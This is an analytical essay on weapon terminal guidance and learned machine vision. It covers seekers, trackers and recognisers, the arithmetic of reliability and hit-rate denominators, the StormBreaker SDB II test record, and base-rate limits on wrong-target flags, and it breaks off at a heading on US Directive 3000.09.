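# Terminal guidance: how reliable it must be, and why learned machine vision falls short

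## What terminal guidance is and how its reliability is counted

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon onto its target in the last seconds of flight. Missiles, guided bombs, loitering munitions (one-way attack drones that can circle during the search for a target) and a growing share of small attack drones depend on it. Most of these weapons use a seeker, an onboard sensor and processor that finds and follows the target. A seeker may sense heat, radar echoes or reflected laser light, or it may use ordinary camera images. *Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions* (1997), a survey by AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, dates television guidance, in which an operator watches the image, to the Second World War. Learned vision is newer. It is image software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on example pictures, and it now runs on processors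 cheap enough for single-use drones. Its reliability depends on which part of the guidance it performs and on how people count its successes and failures.

### The phases of flight

Engineers usually divide a guided missile's flight into three phases. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, calls them boost, midcourse and terminal. During boost, the missile gets up to speed and takes a rough heading from its own motion sensors. During midcourse, it flies towards the target's expected position, often with updates from a radar or an aircraft elsewhere. This phase is meant to bring the missile close enough, and on a suitable approach, for its seeker to pick up the target. The terminal phase can start anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. Some short-range missiles skip the midcourse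 phase because their seekers pick up the target before launch and home on it all the way, but all precision guided missiles have a terminal phase.

Midcourse guidance gives way to terminal guidance when the weapon's seeker detects the target and the weapon begins to steer by it. Until then, AGARD explains, the weapon has to use other references, such as coordinates, a compass direction or commands from its launcher. The same division applies to an FPV drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera view. The pilot's flying corresponds to midcourse guidance. The terminal phase corresponds to last-mile targeting, a function that flies the drone on to a target the pilot has selected even if the radio link drops. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* places the handover at the moment when the drone is within sight of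 the target and the operator has confirmed it. The study, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

A weapon needs terminal guidance because the target's position is never known perfectly and the weapon's estimate of its own position drifts as it flies. AGARD judged in 1997 that, because of these errors, no autonomous stand-off weapon of the day could achieve precision accuracy without a terminal sensor. It also expected better satellite navigation to bring weapons without a seeker to within about three metres of a fixed target. But if the target is a vehicle that drives off after launch, even coordinates that were perfect at launch will be out of date.

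The terminal phase therefore corrects the errors left by earlier phases, but no later phase can correct its own. A midcourse error of 50 metres does no harm if the seeker can still detect the target and there is time to steer the error out, but the same error in the final second causes a miss. A weapon closing at 250 metres a second covers its last 500 metres in two seconds, so a seeker that loses the target for one second loses half the time left for correction. The weapon cannot stop and look again, though some loitering munitions can abandon a dive and climb away for another pass, but only if the decision comes early enough.

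How far a missile can miss and still succeed depends on its warhead. Palumbo contrasts two families of air-defence missile. Standard Missile-2 and the PAC-2 version of Patriot carry a warhead that throws fragments, so they only have to pass within its lethal radius of the target. Standard Missile-3 and Patriot PAC-3 destroy their targets by collision, so they have to hit very close to a chosen point on the target's body. A miss distance that counts as a success for the first family could therefore count as a failure for the second.

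### Finding, recognising, holding and steering

The last phase consists of four jobs. Finding means detecting an object that stands out from its surroundings. Recognising means identifying what kind of object it is. Holding the lock means continuing to follow one particular object or patch of image from one moment to the next. Steering to impact means turning the object's apparent motion into movements of fins or rotors.

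Published accounts group these jobs differently. CSIS describes automatic target recognition, the military name for software that finds objects and identifies them, as a sequence of detecting, classifying and tracking, so the term covers three of the four jobs although it names only one. AGARD describes the seeker's work as running from detection through tracking to the steering commands, and adds that many seekers do only part of this. A claim that a drone "has target recognition" can thus mean that it tells a tank from a lorry, or only that it follows whatever the pilot marked, and these two abilities fail for different reasons.

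A laser-guided bomb leaves finding and identifying the target to a person, who points a laser at it. The bomb recognises nothing and follows the bright spot, "not the target itself", as AGARD puts it. If the laser is on the wrong building, the bomb will fly accurately there. Early heat-seeking missiles locked on to a hot spot, which on an aircraft seen from the side tends to be the exhaust plume behind it, so the lock could be sound but the aim point poor. Designers compensated by making the missiles aim ahead of the hot spot, and later imaging seekers could pick out a chosen part of the aircraft.

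Steering is the most settled of the four. The usual method, proportional navigation, makes the weapon turn in proportion to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating. If that line keeps a constant direction while the distance shrinks, the weapon and target are on a collision course. Most homing weapons used this method for forty years up to the 1980s, and many still use it or a close variant. A simpler method keeps the weapon pointed straight at the target. It works against stationary targets, but wind pushes the weapon off course. Both methods are limited by the accuracy of the target position they receive, so if the lock has slid from a vehicle to the hedge beside it, the weapon will steer towards the hedge.

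### Trackers, recognisers and learned vision

A tracker is software that follows an object already pointed out to it, without having to identify it. In its simplest form, it stores the patch of image under the pilot's marker, looks for the best match nearby in the next frame, updates the patch and repeats. It can follow a tank, a haystack or a shadow. Its great practical strength is that it can follow a vehicle nobody has ever photographed. But because it does not identify the object, it may jump to a similar one that crosses in front or gradually drift onto the background, and the matching process does not detect the error.

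A recogniser finds and classifies objects in an image. It doesn't need a pilot to point out the target, and it can find a target again after losing it. But it can recognise only the categories it was trained on, and it processes each image separately, so its classification can change from one frame to the next. Many systems combine a recogniser with a tracker. In one that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot picks out a moving truck and flips a switch, then one algorithm follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. Trackers can also use learned vision, so the two are distinguished by the job they do rather than the kind of software they use.

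A network is trained by correcting its errors on labeled pictures. People collect the pictures and mark where each vehicle is and what type it is. The network starts with millions of adjustable numbers set to more or less arbitrary values. It is given a picture and produces an answer, and a training program measures how far the answer is from the label, then changes each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is repeated many thousands of times with other pictures. Because no engineer specifies what a tank looks like, the network learns whatever visual patterns separated the labels in that collection, and some of these may come from the season, the camera or the usual background.

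Developers test a trained model on images kept out of training. CSIS reports that the Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence built its collection of combat footage this way. The volunteers and companies who labelled the footage had written standards that required them to account for factors such as image resolution and season. A separate validation set, with no overlap with the training data, contained tanks that were harder to recognise because they were in other colours, camouflaged, or hidden in bushes or under anti-drone netting. The team also found that several small networks, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Its earliest models, trained on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, became much less useful when the front moved and the footage came from drones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images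 a system was trained on and those it receives in use.

A recogniser gives each answer a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The designer sets a threshold, and the system ignores answers that score below it. Lowering the threshold lets through more real targets, but also more rocks and tractors. The score is the output of a calculation shaped by training, so 0.95 can be read as a 95 percent chance of being right only where someone has checked scores against outcomes on similar images and found that they match. Engineers call this match calibration. A tracker may also produce a score, but it usually measures how closely the new patch resembles the old one, which is no evidence that the first patch was a tank.

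### Reliability, hit rate and the choice of denominator

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a thing does its job under stated conditions. According to Adams's *Reliability*, a short NASA explainer, a reliability statement is complete only if it gives the probability, the intended function, the period of time and the conditions. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, adds that failure must also be defined, and that the period can be measured in miles, landings or cycles of operation as well as in clock time. For a one-way weapon, the natural unit is a single attack.

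Most published figures are vague about the intended function. "Works" might mean that the weapon struck the vehicle somewhere, struck the weak part, or put the vehicle out of action. Reliability Analytics' *Common Definitions Related to Reliability, Maintainability and Availability*, a glossary on an engineering blog, has a separate term, system effectiveness, for the chance that a missile kills its target when called upon. Drone operators told CSIS that their guidance gets a drone within a "reasonable impact radius", so that it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point. The unit that launched the drone may count such a hit as a failure even though the guidance succeeded.

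A hit rate is simpler: hits divided by attempts. The trouble lies in the attempts. An invented weapon makes this plain. Suppose an attack has to pass through five stages, made up of the journey to the target area and the four jobs above, with chances of success of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. Each figure is the chance of passing that stage for a weapon that has passed all the earlier ones. The chance of passing all five is their product:

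0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

No stage is worse than 90 percent, yet three attacks in ten fail. The table follows 1,000 such weapons from launch to impact.

| Point reached | Chance of passing this stage | Weapons left | The final 694 hits as a share of weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | – | 1,000 | 69% |
| Arrived in the target area | 0.95 | 950 | 73% |
| Found the target | 0.95 | 903 | 77% |
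| Recognised it and locked on | 0.90 | 812 | 86% |
| Held the lock to the end | 0.90 | 731 | 95% |
| Hit | 0.95 | 694 | 100% |

A manufacturer could truthfully give this weapon's hit rate as 69 percent per launch, 73 percent per arrival or 86 percent per lock. Losses before arrival widen the gap between the rate per launch and the other two. If jamming stops 60 percent of the weapons on the way, the rate per launch drops to 29 percent while the rate per arrival stays at 73 percent. A commander deciding how many weapons to send needs the rate per launch, while an engineer who wants to know whether the seeker works needs the rate per arrival or per lock.

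Hits per lock is also the easiest figure to inflate. For example, a recogniser with a low threshold might lock on to 80 of 100 targets and hit 56, a rate of 70 percent per lock. With a higher threshold that accepts only clear views, it might lock on to 40 and hit 36. The rate per lock rises to 90 percent, but the recogniser hits 20 fewer targets.

Multiplying the stages' chances of success also shows that one excellent component cannot make the whole weapon reliable. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships and their weapons, nobody can assess a system's chance of working without knowing the chances for its parts. In the invented weapon, perfect recognition and a lock that never fails would raise the total only to 86 percent, because the other three stages could still fail. To reach 90 percent overall with five equal stages, each must succeed about 98 percent of the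 time. These figures cover only the stages up to impact, and including a warhead that works 95 percent of the time would lower the original 69 percent to 66.

The success rates being multiplied must come from the same conditions, because bad conditions affect several stages at once. Suppose that finding and holding the target each succeed 98 percent of the time in clear air and 82 percent in haze, and that half of all attacks meet haze. Each stage then averages 90 percent. Both stages succeed in 96 percent of attacks in clear air and 67 percent in haze, so the combined average of about 82 percent is too low for clear air and too high for haze.

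Real figures are seldom this detailed. AGARD repeats a report that about 7 percent of the roughly 90,000 tonnes of munitions dropped by American aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War were precision guided. According to the report, 90 percent of these hit, compared with 25 percent of ordinary bombs. AGARD does not say what counted as a hit. The count covers only munitions that were dropped, so it leaves out sorties that turned back without dropping their bombs, for instance because of cloud.

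The Ukrainian figures have the same gap. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed about 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. Elsewhere CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised "target engagement success" from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A mission probably starts at launch, but an engagement may start only when the drone has arrived and a target is in view. If so, the engagement figures exclude drones lost to jamming on the way. CSIS also describes the gain as three to four times, which fits only the top of the earlier range, since a rise from 10 percent to 70 would be sevenfold. Its remark that one or two drones now often do what took eight or nine is easier to use, because it counts drones used. Eight or nine drones per success is a rate of about 12 percent, close to what the operators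 reported, and one or two is a rate of 50 percent or more. These are estimates from people who fly or sell the systems, and they are better evidence of a large improvement than of any particular number.

### Why per-frame accuracy is not attack reliability

Developers of image software often report accuracy per image, but the software must process many images during an attack. CSIS notes that real-time recognition means handling 30 or more frames a second. At 30 frames a second, a five-second final approach contains 150 frames. If a recogniser is right on 99 percent of frames, and errors are independent from frame to frame, its chance of completing the approach without a mistake is 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. A 90 percent chance would require about 99.93 percent accuracy per frame, or one error in some 1,400 frames.

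The 22 percent figure is wrong as a forecast of how attacks end, because it wrongly assumes that errors are independent and that a single error makes an attack fail.

Errors are correlated because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A thirtieth of a second later, the sun is at the same angle, the same branch covers the same half of the vehicle, and the same smoke hangs in front of it. Whatever caused an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so errors come in bursts with long clean stretches between them. If the same 1 percent of bad frames come in half-second blocks of 15, the approach contains ten blocks, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad. The chance of a clean run then rises from 22 percent to 90 percent, even though per-frame accuracy is unchanged. In the extreme case, where a whole approach is either good or bad, the chance is 99 percent.

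The second assumption fails because a tracker can keep following a target through a short gap in detections. In Palumbo's description of a homing missile, a guidance filter uses the seeker's noisy measurements to estimate the target's position, speed and acceleration. When a frame is missing, the filter can briefly predict the target's position by assuming that it keeps moving as it was, and the tracker then searches around that position. A truck moving at a steady speed will probably be near the predicted position a tenth of a second later. With each further missing frame, though, the prediction gets worse, the search area grows, and the tracker becomes more likely to pick up a different object.

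The two corrections have opposite effects. Suppose a tracker can bridge three missing frames but loses the target at the fourth. If errors were independent, four bad frames in a row would occur in roughly one or two attacks in a million, and the 1 percent error rate would hardly matter. If errors come in half-second bursts, nearly one attack in ten contains a gap too long to bridge. The same 99 percent accuracy per frame can therefore mean a lock that almost never fails or one that fails in about a tenth of attacks, depending only on how long the bursts last.

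The timing of a burst of errors also matters. If the seeker loses the target for half a second early in the approach, it has time to find it again, and its information generally improves as the distance closes and the target grows larger in the picture. In the last half-second, the weapon just continues along its existing path, which is good enough against a parked lorry but may not be against one that has just turned. The type of error matters too. A frame with no detection leaves a gap for the tracker to bridge, while a run of frames in which the wrong vehicle is marked with high confidence can pull the lock across to that vehicle. To learn how often attacks succeed, testers therefore have to run whole approaches, keep the frames in order and count the outcome of each approach.

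### Why the requirement differs from weapon to weapon

No single reliability figure applies to all terminal guidance, partly because reliability depends on the target. The same seeker will be more reliable against a large building at known coordinates than against a moving vehicle among similar vehicles.

How reliable a weapon must be depends on the consequences of a miss. If attacks fail independently, a weapon with a 15 percent chance of hitting per launch needs 15 launches for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, and a weapon at 69 percent needs two. Fifteen cheap drones for one armoured vehicle can be a reasonable exchange. A ship with a missile seconds away may have time to fire only two interceptors, and the ship may be lost if they miss. Assuming independence is again optimistic, since fifteen drones running the same software in the same fog may all fail together.

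A unit can make up for a low hit rate by sending more weapons, but each one adds to the risk of hitting the wrong object. If each launch carries a 1 percent chance of a wrong hit, 15 launches carry about a 14 percent chance of at least one. Further launches do not reduce the harm from a wrong hit, which can include civilian deaths and breaches of the law. A force may therefore reasonably accept a 15 percent hit rate but refuse a 1 percent chance of a wrong hit per launch.

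Finally, how reliable the function must be depends on what else the force could have used. If jamming cuts the radio link in the final few hundred metres, a pilot without last-mile targeting will usually lose the drone, so last-mile targeting that succeeds half the time is a large gain. It would be a poor choice if an aircraft could instead hold a laser on the target and drop a bomb of the kind that reportedly hit nine times in ten in 1991.

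## The StormBreaker bomb: how a reliability requirement is set and tested

A weapon's buyer has to set a numerical reliability requirement before anyone can test whether the weapon meets it. The US Small Diameter Bomb II, which Raytheon makes under the name StormBreaker, has a long public record of such requirements and of attempts to meet them. Much of that record comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation, which judges weapons independently of the military services that buy them and reports to Congress each year.

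### Three sensors and three modes of attack

StormBreaker is a 250-pound bomb that unfolds wings after release and glides to its target. According to DOT&E, its seeker has a millimetre-wave radar, an infrared imaging sensor and a laser sensor. The radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and picks up their echoes. It works in the dark and through cloud or smoke that would block a camera, but its picture is coarse. The infrared sensor forms a finer picture from heat, though thick cloud blocks it. The laser sensor detects only a reflected laser spot.

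Normal attack, the main mode, uses the radar and the infrared sensor, and is the only one of the three that depends on the bomb recognising a target. The launching aircraft or a controller on the ground keeps sending the gliding bomb updated target positions by radio. Near the end, the seeker searches around the latest position, finds the vehicle, classifies it if it can and guides the bomb to it. In laser illuminated attack, the bomb homes on the laser spot. In coordinate attack, it flies to a fixed position using satellite navigation and its own motion sensors.

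### Published and withheld requirements

The clearest requirement is for "free-flight reliability", roughly the share of bombs that work properly after release. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2018 put the requirement at 0.80 by the end of initial operational testing and 0.85 by the end of the second production lot. The report gave no confidence level, and the requirement is incomplete without one. Four successes in five drops and 80 in 100 both give 0.80, but the five drops are much weaker evidence.

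The Pentagon also set a required probability of single-shot kill, the chance that one bomb destroys its target. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2019) gives this requirement as an average over a list of target types and, in a much stricter form, for each target type in each listed combination of environment and threat. The levels appear only as codes, T-1 and T-3, so an outsider cannot tell whether the required probability is, say, 0.5 or 0.9. The performance tables give no maximum miss distance.

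The edition for December 2022, the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)*, adds some results. The table sets them beside DOT&E's figures.

| Requirement | Published level | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flight reliability | 0.80, then 0.85 | 45 of 56 scored bombs, or 0.80 |
| Kill probability, averaged over target types | Withheld (T-1) | No figure |
| Kill probability, each target type in each condition | Withheld (T-3) | Not achieved |
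| Error in target positions sent over the Link 16 radio network | 60 metres | No figure |
| Mission planning time per bomb | 5 minutes | Over 50 minutes |
| Share of stock available for use, above 3,000 bombs | 0.90 | 0.996 |

The last row shows that almost every bomb in storage was available. It doesn't measure how many would hit. The 60-metre figure matters more for terminal guidance, because it limits how far from the expected position the seeker may have to search. If the Pentagon's abbreviation has its usual meaning, nine errors in ten must fall within that distance. The same requirement allows up to 12 seconds between messages. A lorry at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time, so the bomb also has to predict where a moving target is going.

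### The record before operational testing

By the end of fiscal 2016, DOT&E had counted 15 successes in 19 guided test flights in normal attack mode, including correct classification of the target as wheeled or tracked. One other bomb struck the secondary target, and three flights had failures. This classification can distinguish a lorry from a tank, but not an army lorry from a civilian one.

A year later, DOT&E reported 19 successes in 22 flights, again with three failures. Three new flights cannot account for the change, since three more successes would bring the earlier total only to 18. Either DOT&E had begun counting the bomb that hit the secondary target as a success or the list of flights had changed, and DOT&E does not explain which.

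According to the same report, the bomb's normal attack mode worked well against moving vehicles but had difficulty, in some conditions, with stationary ones. A likely reason is that movement shifts the frequency of a radar echo, which separates a moving vehicle from the ground behind it, while a parked vehicle has to stand out by its shape or brightness alone. In laser mode, the guidance algorithm was inadequate against moving targets. Later software reduced both problems, and new procedures also helped with stationary targets.

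Between October 2016 and May 2018, the Air Force made the tests harder by degrading or jamming satellite navigation, using targets that stopped and started, and adding decoys and objects that the classifier might confuse with targets. Reliability still rose as the engineers fixed faults. DOT&E reports 28 successes in 38 attempts (0.74) for the earlier developmental tests, 26 in 32 (0.81) for the harder series and 17 in 20 (0.85) for the first operational drops. It called the last figure acceptable as an estimate, but said there was too little data to show that the bomb would meet its final requirement.

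### Scoring the 59 operational drops

F-15E crews released 59 bombs in the operational test between June 2018 and May 2019. A scoring board judged that 45 had worked reliably and 11 had failed in free flight. It declared the other three "no tests", meaning something artificial about the trial had spoiled the result. A no test doesn't count toward reliability, so the board's figure is 45 out of 56, or 80.4 percent.

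DOT&E disagreed with the board about two of the 11 failures. In both, a ground controller's equipment had sent the bomb faulty guidance. DOT&E classified the two drops as no-tests because the equipment was not in service and did not represent what troops would use. This raised DOT&E's score to 45 out of 54, or 83.3 percent, but the board kept its original score. If all 59 releases are counted, the success rate is 76.3 percent.

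DOT&E's ruling is defensible, since a bomb that follows a wrong instruction has not malfunctioned. But DOT&E also found that controllers passed wrong targeting data to bombs because they were using several kinds of radio equipment and did not know them well. The Pentagon had no standard equipment to give them. A hit rate per launch should therefore probably count such drops as failures.

Free-flight reliability and hit rate differed for other reasons too. Of the first 31 operational drops, seven did not hit the target as planned, a success rate of 77 percent. A crew's planning error kept target updates from reaching one bomb, and wrong radio keys kept them from reaching another. A third bomb, in coordinate attack, seems to have guided correctly, but the sensor that sets the height of the explosion did not work.

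The nine failures that DOT&E accepted had the following causes:

- a gyroscope in the navigation unit failed (one bomb)
- the protective cover over the seeker's dome struck the dome as it came off (one bomb)
- an electrical transient followed the ejection of the cover (two bombs)
- cryptographic software failed (two bombs)
- the seeker or its algorithms performed inadequately (three bombs)

Problems with finding, recognising or following the target account for at most a third of the failures. The programme had found the root cause of every failure except the gyroscope's. It was still changing the way the cover came off, and it had put the remaining fixes into the next software release, so the 59 drops could not show whether those fixes worked. There was reason for caution, because one of the operational failures looked like a fault from October 2014 that engineers thought they had already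 fixed.

DOT&E judged reliability "slightly below the threshold" for that stage. Both scores are above 0.80, so DOT&E presumably meant a threshold of 0.85.

### From the F-15E to other aircraft

The Air Force fielded the bomb on the F-15E in September 2020, and DOT&E rated it effective and suitable on that aircraft. The Navy then tried it on the F/A-18. DOT&E's fiscal 2021 article, *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II*, reports that all four of those missions failed, yet it calls the weapon reliable. Three failed because of configuration errors, trouble joining the radio network and faults in the aircraft's software, and the fourth was still being analyzed.

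DOT&E's fiscal 2024 article, *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, records two successful operational tests on the F/A-18 and none on the F-35. The Navy made seven attempts at the two remaining F/A-18 tests without completing either. Bad weather stopped three attempts, wrong cryptographic keys stopped two, and a bomb that failed to release from its rack stopped another. The last was hampered by a weapon malfunction, bad weather and incompatible radio networks. A separate developmental test had revealed an anomaly in the targeting software, and the programme planned to correct the anomaly and verify the fix in fiscal 2025. *Navy declares initial operational capability for SDB II on Super Hornet* (Cosgrove, 2026) reports that the Navy first used the bomb operationally in 2025 and has since declared it ready for initial operational use on the F/A-18.

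### How many successes prove a reliability?

The simplest reliability test is an unbroken run of successes. If a bomb has reliability R and each drop is independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. An unreliable bomb will seldom produce a long run, so a long run is evidence that the bomb is reliable.

To decide how long the run must be, the tester picks a confidence level C, for example 0.90. The run has to be long enough that a bomb with a reliability of exactly R would manage it no more than 1 − C of the time, here one time in ten. At the limit:

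R^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) = ln(1 − C), and therefore:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The tester rounds the answer up to a whole number of drops. The table uses 90 percent confidence, and its last column shows the cost of the bombs at the Pentagon's average of $194,000 each in 2015 dollars. Aircraft, crews, targets and test ranges would cost extra.

| Reliability to show | Straight successes required | Cost of the bombs |
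|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | $2 million |
| 90% | 22 | $4 million |
| 95% | 45 | $9 million |
| 99% | 230 | $45 million |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | $447 million |

Each step in reliability, from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, multiplies the number of test drops needed by about ten. The drops in the last row would have used up three-quarters of the 3,039 production bombs Raytheon had delivered by the end of 2022.

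The test's 90 percent confidence level means that a bomb whose true reliability is 90 percent or lower will pass all 22 drops at most one time in ten. It does not mean that a bomb that passes has a 90 percent chance of being good. A bomb that succeeds 95 percent of the time comfortably meets the requirement, but it has only a 32 percent chance of getting through 22 drops without a failure, so the tester would reject it about two times in three. Allowing one failure reduces these rejections but lengthens the test to 38 drops.

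A 100 percent success rate means little without the number of drops. Five successes in five drops, for example, would show with 90 percent confidence only that reliability is at least 63 percent. The Aviationist's *StormBreaker SDB II Achieves 100% Success Rate During F-35C Testing* (2024) presumably refers to developmental flights, because DOT&E recorded no operational tests on the F-35 in the fiscal year the article appeared.

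### What 45 out of 56 can establish

StormBreaker had failures, so the zero-failure formula does not apply to it. The general method is to go through the possible values of the true reliability, p, and discard those that would make the observed result too surprising. If p is the chance that a single drop succeeds, the chance of exactly k successes in 56 drops is:

(56 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(56 − k)

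The first term is the number of ways of picking which k drops succeed. To find the lower end of a 95 percent interval, the tester adds up the chances of 45, 46 and so on up to 56 successes, then lowers p until the total is 2.5 percent, which happens at 67.6 percent. For the upper end, the tester adds up the chances of 45 successes or fewer and raises p until that total is 2.5 percent, which happens at 89.8 percent. Statisticians call the result an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Over many trials, intervals built this way contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time. The zero-failure formula is the lower half of the same calculation when every drop succeeds.

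The interval for 45 out of 56 is therefore about 68 to 90 percent. It includes 80 and 85 percent, but also 70 percent, so the test did not establish whether the bomb met its requirement. At the confidence level used in the table above, the test demonstrated a reliability of at least 72 percent. DOT&E's score of 45 out of 54 gives an interval of 71 to 92 percent. The scoring of the two disputed bombs changes the estimate by three points, while the interval is 22 points wide, so a larger test would have reduced the uncertainty more than resolving the dispute.

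### New conditions and retrained software

These calculations assume that every drop has the same chance of success and that future attacks will resemble the test, so they don't cover untested conditions. The 56 scored bombs came from one type of aircraft and from all three attack modes, so their average may not hold for any single mode. For example, all eight laser drops hit close to the laser spot, but that shows only a reliability of at least 75 percent, at 90 percent confidence. DOT&E also noted that the vehicles in its damage analysis stood in for older tanks and that the simulation had no data on modern small boats. In 2024, safety rules at land test ranges kept the Navy from dropping the bomb from as far away as the requirement calls for.

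The stricter kill requirement is difficult to test because it applies to every target in every condition. DOT&E lists six kinds of target, from tanks to patrol boats. Testing each in just four kinds of weather and terrain would mean 24 combinations, and 22 straight successes in each would take 528 drops.

The programme addressed this problem with simulation. Aircraft carried the seeker past targets more than 2,260 times in varied terrain and weather, and Raytheon used the recordings to improve its computer model of the bomb's flight. The seeker ran for 483 hours on those flights without a failure. That is good evidence that the hardware keeps running, but weaker evidence that it picks the right target, since three seeker or algorithm problems appeared in the operational drops. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says models are needed because live testing of every combat scenario "is simply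 not feasible", but that testers must keep checking them against physical results. StormBreaker shows the need for these checks. According to the Department of Defense, DOT&E found that the bomb had not met the stricter kill requirement because its measured performance was significantly lower than simulation had predicted. The programme began changing the software to improve classification and tracking.

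Every such change raises the question of how much of the earlier evidence still applies. DOT&E does not describe StormBreaker's classifier as a neural network, and engineers can often show that changing one function of conventional software does not affect the others. Even so, the certificate that the bomb works with other military radio systems expires after four years, or as soon as a change affects that ability.

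Retraining a network is a harder case because it changes numbers throughout the network. A network retrained to recognise tanks under snow may start to misclassify tanks in summer fields that it used to get right, and an engineer cannot rule this out by reading the code. Suppose a weapon has 22 straight successes, its makers retrain the network, and the next drop succeeds. Strictly speaking, the first 22 drops tested a different network, so the new version has one success, which shows a reliability of at least 10 percent at 90 percent confidence.

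That is too strict for the whole weapon, since retraining does not change the wings, the fuze or the gyroscope, and earlier evidence about them still holds. Engineers can also replay old sensor recordings through the new network and check which outputs have changed. Replay is cheap and finds many faults, but only in recorded scenes, and it proves little if the same recordings were used in training. Engineers therefore need to run fresh trials of how the weapon finds, recognises and holds targets after each retraining. To show 90 percent each time, a team that retrained every month would have to fly 264 successful approaches a year.

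### What extra sensors gain and cost

A camera that works in visible light needs a lit target and clear air. StormBreaker's infrared sensor doesn't need a lit target, and its radar depends much less on the weather. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 article, *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, says the radar is the part of the seeker that gives precise guidance in bad weather. With laser guidance, the software doesn't have to recognise the target, but someone has to keep the laser on it, and cloud or smoke can block the beam.

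The benefit of using two sensors depends on how the software combines them. Suppose the radar and the infrared sensor each recognise the right target in 90 percent of attacks, and their failures are independent. If either one is enough, the pair succeeds in 99 percent of attacks. If the bomb accepts a target only when both agree, the figure drops to 81 percent, but the bomb will accept fewer wrong targets.

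Sensor failures are rarely independent, either. The sensors sit behind the same dome and depend on the same target updates, so a cracked dome or a wrong target position can make them fail together. If such shared faults spoil 5 percent of attacks, the success rate when either sensor is enough drops from 99 percent to 94, compared with about 86 percent for one sensor alone. Another sensor would not have prevented six of the nine operational failures. DOT&E's published counts do not separate results by sensor, so nobody can calculate from them how many hits the radar added.

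The Department of Defense put development at about $2.1 billion in 2015 dollars, which raises the average cost of a bomb from $194,000 to $272,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Gives Raytheon $345 Million to Build 1,500+ New StormBreaker Guided Bombs* implies a price of up to $230,000 each under a later contract, including containers and training gear. These figures cover the whole weapon, including its datalink and warhead, and do not give the seeker's cost separately. Each attack mode also needed its own software and test drops, and had its own faults. By April 2022 the programme was paying to replace parts of the seeker and its radar that were becoming obsolete, and bombs with the new parts will also need testing.

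## US Directive 3000.09 and the UN weapons talks: the duty to avoid wrong targets

A figure such as StormBreaker's 80 percent gives the share of weapons that work, but not what happens to the rest. Two weapons could each hit the right vehicle in 80 attacks out of 100, but the first might send all 20 misses into empty fields while the second sends 15 into fields and five into buses. Because their hit rates are the same, a buyer who wants to rule out the second weapon has to set a separate limit on wrong hits.

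That limit needs its own tests. Tests on a range with only one tank can measure how often a weapon misses, but not how often it hits the wrong target. Testers have to add buses, tractors and friendly vehicles, and run many more attacks if the limit is strict. Under the zero-failure formula used for StormBreaker, showing that a weapon meets a 1 percent limit requires 230 attacks without a wrong hit.

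Designers can also trade some wrong hits for misses by making the weapon abandon its attack whenever the recogniser is unsure. A commander would probably refuse that trade when facing tanks on an empty plain, but might insist on it if the tanks were in a town.

### Why a good recogniser can be wrong half the time

The number of wrong flags depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose a recogniser catches 90 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. The table shows its results on 10,000 vehicles.

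| Mix of vehicles | Tanks flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tank per 9 others | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 tank per 99 others | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 tank per 999 others | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The software is the same in every row. If p is the share of vehicles that are tanks, d the share of tanks it catches and f the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags, then:

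share of flags that are tanks = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

As tanks become rarer, the first term shrinks and the second hardly changes.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. In the middle row, the recogniser classifies about 98.9 percent of the vehicles correctly, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would score 99 percent. Testing on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles would also hide the problem, because about 99 percent of the flags would be correct.

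Confidence scores have the same problem. Developers might calibrate a recogniser on that evenly mixed collection so that answers scored 0.95 are right 95 percent of the time. On a road with one tank per 99 other vehicles, a vehicle scored 0.95 as a tank would have about a 16 percent chance of being one, even if every picture were as clear as those in the collection. Raising the threshold reduces false identifications, but the recogniser then misses more tanks.

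If 95 percent of its flags on that road are to be right, a recogniser that still catches 90 percent of tanks can wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 other vehicles. To show this at 90 percent confidence, testers would need to run it on some 4,800 different non-tank vehicles with no wrong flags. The vehicles must differ because 4,800 frames of the same tractor are close to one test.

Wrongly flagging an object as a tank does not always lead to a wrong hit, because a pilot may reject the flag or the object may be an enemy lorry that the force could lawfully attack anyway. But if a drone attacks the first thing it flags and nobody checks, the figures in the middle row imply that roughly half its attacks are on something other than a tank.

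### What Directive 3000.09 requires

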